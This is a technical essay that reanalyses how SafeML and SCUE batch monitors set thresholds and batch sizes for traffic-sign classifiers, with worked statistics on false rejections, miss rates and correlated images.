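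Errors in the two directions do not necessarily cancel out. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the road-safety group Johanna.be tested the system over about 400 km in July 2026. In 30 km/h zones, the car often displayed a limit of 50, and it exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested. The group campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, and a study that Tesla released that September found that its cars do not speed excessively. The screen showed that the system had recognised the roadside "30" signs while displaying 50 as the limit. This bears directly on t, because a batch of those sign readings could have had an inaccuracy of zero. The fault lay somewhere between reading the sign and deciding which limit applied, where no monitor of the sign classifier would find it.

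How errors are spread over time also matters. Suppose a batch holds ten images of each of five signs, and the car classifies each sign by a majority vote among its images. Twenty errors make the batch 40% inaccurate however they are spread. If they are spread evenly, four of the ten images of each sign are wrong and the car still gets all five signs right, but if they are concentrated on two signs, it gets both wrong.

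Oboril and colleagues give a similar example, in which one failure to detect an object lasts for 500 frames out of 1,000, or 100 failures last for five frames each. Their model treats the two as equal, and they list this among its limits. The effect is visible in their trial of an academic object detector on 1.4 hours of recordings, which contained three severe failures lasting 17 frames in total. Counting frames, they estimated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting the three failures instead would give one every two hours or so. (Both figures are pessimistic, because the researchers assumed that every undetected vehicle was standing still.)

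Developers can deal with some of this by setting more than one limit. For example, they could count a batch as inaccurate if its overall error rate is above 10% or if the classifier misreads any one stop sign in most of that sign's images. But a monitor based on statistical distance gives the whole batch a single score, which doesn't show which limit is at risk. A batch of foggy parking signs and a batch of foggy stop signs may get the same score.

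### Luck near the limit

Even with a well-founded t, whether a batch counts as inaccurate is often a matter of chance. Suppose the classifier misreads half of all signs in a certain kind of fog in the long run. A batch of 50 will contain 25 errors on average, but the number varies from batch to batch. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the measured inaccuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the long-run error rate and n is the number of images. For a batch of 50, this is about seven percentage points when p is 0.5 and about four when p is 0.1.

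A monitor can at best measure the conditions, such as the density of the fog. Even if it did this perfectly and always gave the correct long-run error rate, it would still misjudge some batches. With t at 50%, it would accept every batch when the rate is 45%, but about 20% of those batches would contain 26 or more errors and count as missed. It would reject every batch when the rate is 55%, but about 28% of those would contain 25 or fewer errors and count as false rejections.

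A stricter limit does not solve the problem. If t is 10%, a batch of 50 is inaccurate when it has six or more errors. When the long-run error rate is 8%, about 21% of batches will have that many. When the rate is 12%, about 44% of batches will have five or fewer, so nearly half of the rejections at that rate will count as false. A monitor can avoid these mistakes only by detecting which individual images the classifier has misread, and batch monitors do not attempt this.

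Batch accuracy varies more when several images show the same sign, because the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. If the 50 images show ten signs, five images each, and the classifier gets all five right or all five wrong, the batch contains only ten independent results. The standard deviation near 50% then rises from seven percentage points to about 16.

Any monitor will therefore look worse on a test with many batches near the limit than on a test with few. Researchers can reduce this effect by reporting the miss rate separately for different levels of inaccuracy. With t at 10%, missing a batch with six errors is partly bad luck, but missing one with 30 errors is a failure of the monitor. Researchers can also leave out the batches closest to the limit, as long as the excluded range is narrow. With t at 50%, excluding batches within two standard deviations of the limit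 would remove those with error rates from about 36% to 64%.

### The first systematic attempt to set a threshold

The original SafeML papers left the batch size and the threshold to the user. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad et al., 2022) was the first in that line of work to set both by a fixed procedure. It treated the tolerated error separately from the threshold, as a design decision that follows from the application's requirements.

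Most of the experiment took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where an autopilot drove in three styles. The "safe" driver stayed 30% below the speed limit, obeyed every sign and kept five metres from other cars. The "moderate" driver drove at the limit, ignored half of the signs and kept three metres away. The "dangerous" driver sped, ignored all signs and kept no distance. The classifiers' three output classes appear to be these styles, which would make their task recognising a way of driving rather than reading signs. Farhad and colleagues explain that they needed data with known right answers to test the monitor, and did not intend the styles as an accurate model of risk.

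They first used power analysis to calculate how many samples a batch needs. Power analysis finds the number of samples required to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. They calculated the size of the difference from their training and test data using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest number required for any of the three styles was 91 samples. They multiplied this by a safety factor of 1.3, which gives 118, and settled on 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

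The calculation gives the number of samples needed to detect a difference between the training and test data. That difference may not correspond to the one the monitor is meant to detect, between batches with few errors and batches with many. Standard power analysis also assumes independent samples, but two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical.

To set the threshold τ, Farhad and colleagues then ran a classifier on labelled test data, picked out the samples it got wrong, and measured their distance from a random selection of the training data. They used the average distance as the starting value of τ. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, this was 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A common rule places the threshold three standard deviations from the average, but the researchers did not want to rely on its assumption of a normal distribution. They instead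 raised τ in steps of 0.1 standard deviation, or 0.002 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. At each step they recorded the share of bad batches the monitor rejected, which is one minus the miss rate, and the share of good batches it rejected, which is the false rejection rate.

Increasing τ can only reduce both shares. Its starting value may already be too high because it is an average, and some distances fall below it. If the distances of entirely wrong batches were spread evenly around 0.087, the monitor would miss half of them before τ first increased.

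The definitions of "good" and "bad" are the study's main weakness. A good batch had 80% accuracy, or 96 right answers out of 120, and a bad batch had no right answers. Farhad and colleagues chose this extreme to keep the number of false alarms low, but the two definitions leave out every batch with 25 to 119 errors. The test therefore doesn't count accepting a batch with 60 errors as a miss, or rejecting it as either a success or a false rejection.

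This makes the monitor look better than it is, as the nearest-neighbour classifier's average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances illustrate (0.083 for wrong answers and 0.019 for right ones). Chance variation aside, the distance of a mixed batch is at most the weighted average of the two:

| Errors in a batch of 120 | Greatest expected distance | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (20%) | 0.032 | Good |
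| 60 (50%) | 0.051 | Not counted |
| 75 (62.5%) | 0.059 | Not counted |
| 120 (100%) | 0.083 | Bad |

A threshold τ of 0.06 would separate the good batches from the bad ones in the test without error, but it would also accept a batch with 75 wrong answers. If the tolerated error is 20%, that batch is inaccurate by a wide margin. To catch it, the developers would have to lower τ towards the distances of the good batches. Chance variation would then start to cause false rejections, and the test does not show how many.

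For the moderate driver, the stepwise search produced a suitable threshold for every distance measure except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. For the dangerous driver, the monitor rejected far more good batches for each bad one it caught. Farhad and colleagues don't explain this difference, and they found similar results on two other simulated town maps. Adjusting τ cannot fix the problem, because rejecting fewer good batches would mean missing more bad ones. The monitor performed this poorly even with the easiest possible definition of a bad batch, which suggests that separating batches with 20% errors from batches with 40% would be much harder.

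The study's test on GTSRB used an even wider contrast, between groups of only correctly classified images and groups of only misclassified ones, most of which showed the sign left out of training. A suitable threshold separated the two completely. But this classifier was right 97.5% of the time, so an average batch of 50 would contain one or two errors, and a batch with 50 errors would require a long run of images of the omitted sign. The test included no mixed batches, so it provides no miss rate for a batch with ten or twenty errors.

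## Counting false rejections and missed batches in a traffic-sign experiment

In 2023, Farhad and colleagues tested SCUE on batches whose error rates mostly fell between the 20% and 100% compared in their 2022 simulator study. They counted how many batches each version of the estimator rejected, how many of those rejections were false, and how many inaccurate batches it missed. Some of the numbers do not seem to add up, but readers can use the two published tables to work out a good deal that the paper does not state.

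### Three sets of corrupted signs

The experiment used GTSRB images in batches of 50 and six estimators, one for each distance measure. Farhad and colleagues calibrated the estimators on images with artificial fog and frost. They then evaluated them on three test sets made from images not used for calibration: one with fog and frost again, one with frost and snow, and one with motion blur and blur from poor focus.

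They slid a window along the images and treated the 50 images inside it as one batch. Unlike a calibration batch, a test batch contained however many errors happened to fall in the window. The classifier was right on 64% of the images in the fog-and-frost run and 63% in the frost-and-snow run, so an average batch had about 18 wrong answers. The paper gives no accuracy for the blurred images.

The rejection threshold τ and the tolerated error t were both set to an arbitrary 0.5, so even an average batch, with 18 misread signs, counted as acceptable.

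### The counts at a threshold of 0.5

Each cell gives the number of batches rejected, the number of those rejections that were false, and the number of missed batches.

| Distance measure | Fog and frost | Frost and snow | Motion and defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | 9 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 6 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Anderson–Darling | 10 / 4 / 2 | 16 / 10 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11 / 0 / 1 | 14 / 7 / 3 | 13 / 5 / 0 |
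| Wasserstein | 14 / 7 / 2 | 20 / 13 / 1 | 16 / 8 / 0 |
| Epps–Singleton | 11 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 4 | 16 / 9 / 0 |
| DTS | 17 / 9 / 1 | 19 / 14 / 3 | 23 / 17 / 1 |

With fog and frost, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator appears to have done best. It rejected 11 batches, none falsely, and missed one. The DTS estimator also missed one batch, but 9 of its 17 rejections were false.

All six estimators made more false rejections when the corruptions differed from those in calibration. Together, they made 27 false rejections with fog and frost, 56 with frost and snow, and 53 with blur. Misses totaled 9 with fog and frost, 15 with frost and snow, and 1 with blur. All the estimators judged the same batches, so these totals do not represent six independent tests.

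The least familiar corruptions led to the fewest misses, probably because, for the same number of errors, blur moved the network's internal values further from the training data than fog and frost had. The curve fitted to fog and frost would then give scores that were too high, which has the same effect as lowering τ. A corruption that causes many errors at a small distance would have the opposite effect, as frosted blur did in the runway test by Dario and colleagues. The single miss under blur is therefore weak evidence that SCUE can handle unfamiliar corruptions in general.

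Farhad and colleagues conclude that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator was consistently the most conservative, while DTS and Wasserstein rejected the most batches. The counts support this only for blur. Two other estimators rejected fewer batches than it did with fog and frost, and two did so with frost and snow.

### Rows that do not add up

An estimator must either reject or miss each inaccurate batch, so the number of inaccurate batches in a set should be:

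inaccurate batches = rejections − false rejections + missed batches

Since all six estimators judged the same batches, the answer should be the same for each of them. The paper does not include this check. Applying the formula to the published counts gives the following results:

| Distance measure | Fog and frost | Frost and snow | Motion and defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | 8 | 8 | 8 |
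| Anderson–Darling | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Wasserstein | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Epps–Singleton | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| DTS | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The fog-and-frost set appears to contain from 8 to 12 inaccurate batches, most likely because some batches had an inaccuracy of exactly 0.5. Farhad and colleagues call a rejection false if the batch's inaccuracy is below 0.5, and a batch missed if its inaccuracy is above 0.5. A batch with 25 wrong answers out of 50 fits neither definition. If an estimator rejects such a batch, the formula wrongly counts it as inaccurate.

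On this reading, the true number of inaccurate batches is at most the smallest figure in each column, so the fog-and-frost set had at most 8. If it had exactly 8, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator rejected seven of them, along with four batches that had exactly 25 errors. Those four did not exceed the tolerated error, so under the usual definition they would raise the estimator's false rejections from none to four, the same as for Anderson–Darling and Epps–Singleton.

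The paper also doesn't state how many batches each set contained, so readers can't calculate a false rejection rate. In the second results table, which covers the fog-and-frost set, one of the older monitors rejected 517 batches and missed none, so the set had at least 517 batches. That monitor rejected so freely that it probably rejected every batch, which would make the total exactly 517.

A simple model supports both inferences. If the classifier had a 36% chance of misreading each image, independently of the others, about eight of 517 batches of 50 images would have more than 25 errors, and another seven or eight would have exactly 25.

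Of the 517 batches, 8 were inaccurate and 509 were within the tolerated error. With batches at the limit counted as acceptable, the false rejection rate ranged from 0.6% for Cramér–von Mises to 2.0% for DTS. The miss rate was 12.5% for three estimators and 25% for the other three.

The model's good fit also suggests that the batches differed mainly by chance. A car on the road might drive for hours in clear weather with hardly any errors, then enter fog and have very many. The test set probably contained neither extreme. Under the model, fewer than one test set in four would include even one batch with 30 or more errors, and batches with five or fewer would be rarer still. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often SCUE would reject a batch on a clear day, or how reliably it would catch a batch that was almost entirely wrong.

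Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a later demonstration that provides some evidence about clear days. The German institute, where most of SCUE's developers worked, calibrated a new estimator on 1,500 batches of 50 signs. Ten sample batches from GTSRB scored between 0 and 0.112, while ten batches of house numbers from Google Street View scored between 0.88 and 1. Any threshold between 0.12 and 0.87 would have separated the two groups. But telling house numbers from traffic signs is much easier than telling a batch with 20 errors from one with 30, and the demonstration includes no counts of false rejections or misses.

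### How little eight batches can establish

Five of the six estimators missed no inaccurate batches in the blur set. Their true miss rates could still be high, because the set had only seven or eight inaccurate batches.

If an estimator misses a share m of all inaccurate batches in the long run, its probability of catching eight independent ones in a row is (1 − m)⁸. This probability is 43% if m is 10%, and still about 5% if m is 31%. Zero misses among eight inaccurate batches is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 31% at 95% confidence. With seven inaccurate batches, the limit would be about 35%.

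The same method works when there are some misses. The table shows the highest miss rate compatible with various results at 95% confidence. None of these limits comes from the SCUE paper.

| Inaccurate batches | Missed | Observed miss rate | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 47% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 60% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 81% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1% |
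| 473 | 1 | 0.2% | 1% |

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains how to calculate exact limits of this kind for small samples. In its example, an inspector finds four defective items among twenty. The observed rate is 20%, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 40%.

The more familiar formula adds and subtracts a margin of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. When there are no misses, p and the margin are both zero, so eight successes in eight trials would give a miss rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, recommends exact or Bayesian methods when there are fewer than about 20 to 40 trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on the normal distribution are also unreliable in small tests of language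 models.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no side effects occur in a small trial. A common shortcut, the "rule of 3", divides three by the number of patients to get the upper 95% limit. It works well for 299 observations, giving 1.0%, but for eight it gives 37.5% instead of 31%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels.

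To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 independent inaccurate batches with no misses, or 473 with one miss. GTSRB's test set is too small, because its 12,630 images fill only 252 separate batches of 50, which would not be enough even if all were inaccurate. Stallkamp and colleagues also kept thirty images of each physical sign, so the test set covers only about 421 signs, and separate batches can share signs.

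Collecting inaccurate batches by chance would take far longer. About 8 in 517 batches in the fog-and-frost set were inaccurate. At that rate, a developer would need about 19,000 batches, or nearly a million images, to find 299 inaccurate ones. Corrupting the images more heavily would produce inaccurate batches faster, but the measured miss rate would then apply to heavily corrupted batches.

The sliding window further weakens the evidence, because these limits assume independent trials. If the window advances by one image, each batch shares 49 of its 50 images with the one before, and a single cluster of misread signs can produce several inaccurate batches in a row. The paper doesn't say how far the window moved at each step, but 517 non-overlapping batches would need 25,850 images, about twice as many as the test set contains, so some batches must have overlapped.

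If the evaluation images came from the half of the test set that Farhad and colleagues had not used for calibration, those 6,315 images would fill 126 separate batches. At the same rate, about two would be inaccurate. The eight inaccurate batches could then be a few bad stretches of images counted several times. With only two independent inaccurate batches and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 78%.

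The false rejection rate is less uncertain because acceptable batches were much more common. For DTS, 10 false rejections among 509 acceptable batches give an upper limit of about 3.3%, although overlap makes this figure too low as well.

### A lower threshold and a stricter limit

Farhad and colleagues then tested the same fog-and-frost batches at a second setting and compared SCUE with SafeML's older method, which applies a fixed threshold directly to the statistical distance. They tried the thresholds from their 2022 study and a recalculated set. Each cell again shows rejections, false rejections and missed batches, and a dash means the paper reports no result.

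| Distance measure | SCUE, τ = 0.4 | Fixed thresholds from 2022 | Recalculated fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | 125 / 16 / 23 | 0 / 0 / 104 | 3 / 1 / 103 |
| Anderson–Darling | 133 / 19 / 21 | 61 / 53 / 102 | 7 / 5 / 103 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 139 / 16 / 15 | 89 / 72 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 104 |
| Wasserstein | 129 / 20 / 27 | 517 / 353 / 0 | 71 / 61 / 100 |
| Epps–Singleton | 154 / 35 / 23 | – | – |
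| DTS | 137 / 27 / 29 | – | 42 / 37 / 102 |

The paper's text gives SCUE's threshold τ in this comparison as 0.6, but the table gives it as 0.4. The table must be right, because the number of rejections rose from between 9 and 17 at τ = 0.5 to between 125 and 154, and raising τ to 0.6 could only have reduced it. The confusion probably arose because Farhad and colleagues set the limit at an accuracy of 0.6, which is an inaccuracy of 0.4.

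That limit is the tolerated error, and it changed along with the threshold. A batch was inaccurate if it had more than 25 errors at the first setting, or more than 20 at the second. Two of the fixed thresholds each rejected nothing and missed 104 batches, so 104 batches were inaccurate under the stricter limit, compared with about 8 under the looser one.

The two settings are therefore not points on one trade-off curve. Lowering τ alone keeps every existing rejection and can only add more, so it cannot increase the misses. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov results, however, the setting with 139 rejections had 15 misses, while the setting with 11 rejections had 1.

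The next table uses the published counts to separate the two changes for this estimator, on the assumption that 8 batches had more than 25 errors. Batches exactly at the limit count as acceptable. The paper does not report either of the two middle rows.

| Tolerated error t | Rejection threshold τ | Rejected | False rejections | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 139 | 131 or 132 | 0 or 1 |
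| 0.4 | 0.5 | 11 | 0 | 93 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 139 | 50 | 15 |

If developers tolerate 50% errors, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents at most one miss and adds well over a hundred false rejections. If they tolerate only 40%, the same change prevents 78 misses and adds 50 false rejections. Whether 0.4 is the better threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the tolerated error rate t, and the only justification for the experiment's choice of t is convenience.

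A chart in the paper covers more thresholds but pairs each one with a matching accuracy limit (0.4 with 0.6, 0.3 with 0.7, and so on). It shows how well the scores estimate inaccuracy. A developer who has already fixed the tolerated error needs a different chart, with t held constant while τ varies.

The stricter setting provides better evidence about misses because it has 104 inaccurate batches instead of about 8. SCUE's miss rate ranged from 14% for Kolmogorov–Smirnov to 28% for DTS. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 21% if the batches are independent. This is a respectable result for a difficult test, since most of the 104 inaccurate batches probably had only a few more errors than allowed. The result covers only fog and frost because Farhad and colleagues did not publish counts at this setting for the other two test sets.

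At this setting too, many rejected batches were exactly at the limit of 20 errors. The Wasserstein monitor that rejected 517 batches made 353 false rejections, and of the rest, 104 batches were inaccurate and 60 had exactly 20 errors. SCUE rejected between 28 and 38 of these, depending on the distance measure. Its false rejection rate was between 11% and 18% if they count as false rejections, and between 5% and 10% if only batches with fewer than 20 errors do.

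Choosing a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5 can also change whether a whole dataset is accepted. Fraunhofer IESE applied SCUE to a program that detects people in images. Ten batches from the program's training collection scored between 0.012 and 0.152, and ten batches of street scenes from another collection scored between 0.434 and 0.466. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all ten batches of street scenes, while a threshold of 0.4 would reject them all. The demonstration doesn't include the number of people the program failed to detect in those scenes, so we can't tell which decision would be right.

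### The comparison with fixed thresholds

All but one of the fixed thresholds missed between 97 and 104 of the 104 inaccurate batches. The other missed none but rejected 517 batches. Farhad and colleagues point out that the 2022 thresholds came from the test with an omitted class of sign, not from fog or frost. But recalculating them for the new limit did not help, and the new thresholds caught at most 4 of the 104 inaccurate batches. Dunn and colleagues still described threshold tuning for SafeML as a challenge in 2025.

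Several of the fixed thresholds did worse than random rejection. The 2022 threshold for Kolmogorov–Smirnov rejected 7 of the 104 inaccurate batches (7%) but 72 of the 353 batches with fewer than 20 errors (20%). Setting a threshold too high or too low would not produce this pattern if larger distances went with more errors, as they did for SCUE on the same batches.

The two methods cannot have used the same distances. SCUE's curve is supposed to rise throughout, so rejecting every batch with a score above 0.4 is the same as rejecting every batch above a certain distance. A fixed threshold on the same distances that rejects fewer batches must be higher, so SCUE must also reject every batch that threshold rejects. With Kolmogorov–Smirnov, SCUE rejected 139 batches, 16 of them falsely. The fixed threshold rejected only 89, but 72 of them falsely, so SCUE cannot have rejected all 89. The Anderson–Darling,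 Wasserstein and DTS results contain the same contradiction.

Given identical distances, a well-chosen fixed threshold would have made exactly the same decisions as SCUE, so something besides the threshold must have differed, such as the features or the sample of training images used for comparison. The paper does not report what it was. SCUE's practical advantage is that developers can express the threshold as an estimated share of errors instead of finding a suitable distance for each measure.

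## How many images a batch should hold

Farhad and colleagues used batches of 50 images to test SCUE on GTSRB. A larger batch gives a steadier distance but takes longer to fill. On the road, many images in a batch will show the same sign, and these add much less evidence than the same number of images of different signs.

### What a larger batch buys

A batch differs from the training data by chance even when nothing has changed, and this difference shrinks as the batch grows. With a very large training set, one in ten ordinary batches of 50 images will have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance above about 0.17. For batches of 200, the corresponding distance is about 0.09, because halving the chance difference takes four times as many images.

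Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. A larger batch has more power because there is less noise to hide the difference. In 2022, Farhad and colleagues calculated the number of samples they needed with a standard formula that assumes normally distributed data. In 2023, Farhad and colleagues replaced the formula with a bootstrapped power analysis, which estimates power by drawing many random samples from the available data:

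1. Choose a batch size. Draw that many correctly classified images at random, and the same number of misclassified ones.
2. Measure how far each group lies from the training data.
3. Compare both distances with a critical value, which chance alone would rarely exceed. The researchers started from a probability of 10%.
4. Count the trial as passed if the correctly classified group falls below the critical value and the misclassified group above it.
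5. Repeat the trial many times. The share of trials passed is the estimated power. Increase the batch size until every trial passes.

The researchers applied this to Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and Epps–Singleton, because critical values for the other measures take much longer to compute. All three reached 100% at the same batch size, and the researchers chose 50 images.

They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of the method, and offer two checks instead. First, the three measures agree, although all three used the same data. Second, they compared the new method with the old one on the driving-simulator data, where the new method required 140 samples and the old one 120. The old method's figure included a safety factor, however, and the new method required about 50% more than the 91 samples the old one gave without it.

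The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which made the critical value stricter the more trials they ran. This correction normally protects against chance findings when someone tests many hypotheses. Here the trials are repeated estimates of a single probability, so the correction makes the required batch size depend on how many trials the researchers chose to run.

The main limitation is that the analysis, like the 2022 test on GTSRB, includes no mixed batches. A mixed batch's distance is at most roughly proportional to its share of errors, and the number of images needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. If 50 images are just enough to detect a batch that is entirely wrong, a batch that is 40% wrong needs about 310, and one that is 10% wrong needs about 5,000. These are rough estimates for near-certain detection. With 50 images, SCUE still caught 72% to 86% of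 the batches above 40% inaccuracy, but it also made some false rejections.

Developers who change the batch size also have to reset the rejection threshold τ. In their 2022 tests, Farhad and colleagues found that the distance between misclassified samples and the training data rose with the number of samples. For measures that are sums, such as Cramér–von Mises, the distance rises partly because more values give a larger total.

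### The time it takes to fill

The 120-frame batches in the simulator study covered four seconds of driving. At 100 km/h, a car travels 111 metres in that time, so it may have passed the sign before the monitor reaches a decision.

In the recordings behind GTSRB, a sign stayed in view for an average of 55 images, or 2.2 seconds. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) started from about 133,000 images of 2,416 signs, filmed at 25 frames per second. A batch of 50 consecutive images would take two seconds to collect, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres. The batch would therefore be complete just before the average sign left the picture.

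A car's computer may not be able to classify every frame. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) built a sign recogniser for a small onboard computer and tested it on a 55-minute drive. It examined each sign about five times per second, and at the car's top speed of 71 km/h, signs were typically visible for two to three seconds. Collecting fifty images of one sign would have taken ten seconds, during which a car at that speed travels nearly 200 metres.

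The time a batch takes to fill also depends on how many signs there are. Mishra and colleagues labelled every sign in four videos of Indian roads. The video of a busy city had 53,231 sign images in 27,030 frames, while the video of an unlit rural road had 1,127 in 7,042 frames. On average, a batch of 50 sign images would therefore fill in about 25 frames in the city and in more than 300 on the rural road, where the recogniser also made more errors.

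### Thirty images of one sign

Stallkamp and colleagues limited GTSRB to 30 evenly spaced images of each sign because a car that passes a sign slowly records many nearly identical images. The images of one sign still vary somewhat, since the sign looks small and coarse from a distance and is prone to motion blur up close.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they study patients from a limited number of clinics, because patients of one clinic tend to resemble each other. They measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clusters. Here, each sign is a cluster and its images are the members. The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would carry as much information as n images of one sign:

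effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the batch is worth 30 ÷ 15.5, or about 2, independent images. Filming faster would not help much, because at this ρ even an unlimited number of images of one sign is worth only two independent ones. If ρ is 1, all the images are equivalent and measuring more than one has no advantage, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out for patients.

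A batch of 50 images can therefore hold very different amounts of evidence. The table assumes an illustrative ρ of 0.5, not a measured one.

| Signs shown in the batch | Images of each sign | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 2.0 |

The SCUE experiment was probably close to the first row. Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the test images so that nobody could work out a sign's class from its neighbours. Unless Farhad and colleagues restored the original order, a window of 50 would contain about 47 different signs. This may explain why the error counts in their batches varied roughly as independent errors would. On the road, 50 consecutive images would be closer to the last two rows.

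At a ρ of 0.5, a car would need a batch of roughly 775 images, 30 each of about 26 signs, to collect as much evidence as 50 independent images provide. The GTSRB recordings had about one labelled sign every 15 seconds, so the batch would take more than six minutes to fill, and the car could drive into a fog bank and out again before it was full.

This calculation is pessimistic for some purposes. Fog affects every image in a batch, and the monitor is supposed to detect that shared effect, so ρ should include only the similarity that comes from showing the same sign. A monitor that measured fog from the whole camera picture, instead of from cut-out signs, would not have to wait for new signs.

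Because neighbouring frames are so similar, a system can save computing time by using fewer of them. Mishra and colleagues' recogniser did slightly better overall when it processed every third frame than when it processed every frame, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.5 compared with 78.3. Bodin and Meding (2023), in *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time*, used sequences of 11 images of a sign and ran only one of five trained networks on each image. The combined predictions were about as accurate as when all five networks ran on every image, and took a fifth of the computation.

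### Errors that an average hides

One misread image of a stop sign in a batch of 50 is an inaccuracy of 2%. Even a perfect monitor would give this batch a score of 0.02, which would pass any threshold lenient enough to be practical. If the classifier misreads all 30 images of the stop sign, the inaccuracy is 60% in a batch of 50, 10% in a batch of 300, and just under 4% in the six-minute batch of 775. The largest batch gives the most reliable distance, but it is also the most likely to pass when the classifier has misread every image of a sign.

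Most of the errors in such an average do little harm. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors on two public driving datasets by their consequences, such as how hard a car would have to brake for an object it had missed. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. They scored each frame and then combined the scores for each tracked object, so a dangerous object kept its own score. Their method needs labels, so it can help developers evaluate a system but cannot monitor one on the road.

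### Fixed batches and sliding windows

The simplest monitor fills a batch, makes a decision, empties the batch and starts again. Each image counts once, but the delay in detecting a change in conditions depends on when in the batch the change happens. Suppose that a batch holds 50 images, the monitor rejects any batch that scores above 0.3, and the score always equals the true share of errors. The car enters fog, and the error rate jumps from zero to 60%. If 26 images of the current batch are still to come, the batch will end with about 31% errors and the monitor will reject it. If only 25 are still to come, the batch will end at exactly 30% and pass, and the monitor will reject the next batch, 50 images later. The delay is between 26 and 75 images, or 29 to 83 metres at 25 frames per second and 100 km/h.

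A sliding window always contains the latest 50 images, and the monitor makes a new decision with each image. In the same example, it always reacts after 26 images. It also keeps rejecting for about 25 images after the fog has cleared, because the window still contains foggy images. The monitor has more opportunities for a false rejection because it makes many more decisions per minute.

The length of the window can change the uncertainty score even when the classifier is equally reliable. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) monitored a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. They based their score on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs disagree. To save time, they ran the network once on each of several consecutive frames instead of repeatedly on one. The scene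 changes a little between frames, and this change adds to the measured disagreement. At 30 frames per second, the average score was 0.033 for a window of three frames and 0.065 for nine. At a lower frame rate, the average for nine frames rose to 0.118. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore accept a nine-frame window with the average score at 30 frames per second but reject one at the lower rate. Vogt and colleagues conclude that the car's speed range and the frame rate limit how long the window can be.

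Sliding windows also make calibration harder. Farhad and colleagues could mix GTSRB images freely to obtain every level of inaccuracy, but they note that time-ordered data allow only a sliding window, which may not cover every level.

### Grouping the images by sign

A monitor can instead group all the images of one sign and estimate whether the combined answer for that sign is wrong. The number of images per batch is then no longer fixed, and correctly read parking signs cannot mask a misread stop sign.

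*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this kind developed at Fraunhofer IESE. An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a classifier and estimates the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong, without examining the classifier's internal workings. It uses a decision tree to sort inputs into groups by factors such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. For each group, the developers count the classifier's errors on labelled calibration data and calculate an upper limit on the error rate.

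The 2023 version adds a buffer that stores the classifier's predictions for the current sign and empties when a tracker detects a new one. The combined prediction is the most frequent one in the buffer, and the latest prediction breaks ties. A second decision tree estimates the uncertainty of the combined prediction. It uses the original factors as well as the share of predictions that match the combined one, the number of images so far, the number of different predictions, and the total certainty of the matching predictions.

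Groß and colleagues tested the method on the GTSRB training images, which are still in time order. They added nine kinds of simulated degradation, based on German weather records and street locations, and cut each series to ten images. Answers for single images were wrong 7.89% of the time. Majority voting reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Voting made no difference for the first two images, because two different answers tie. Ten images cover roughly 0.7 seconds of the original recordings. A car at 100 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time, compared with 111 metres during a four-second batch.

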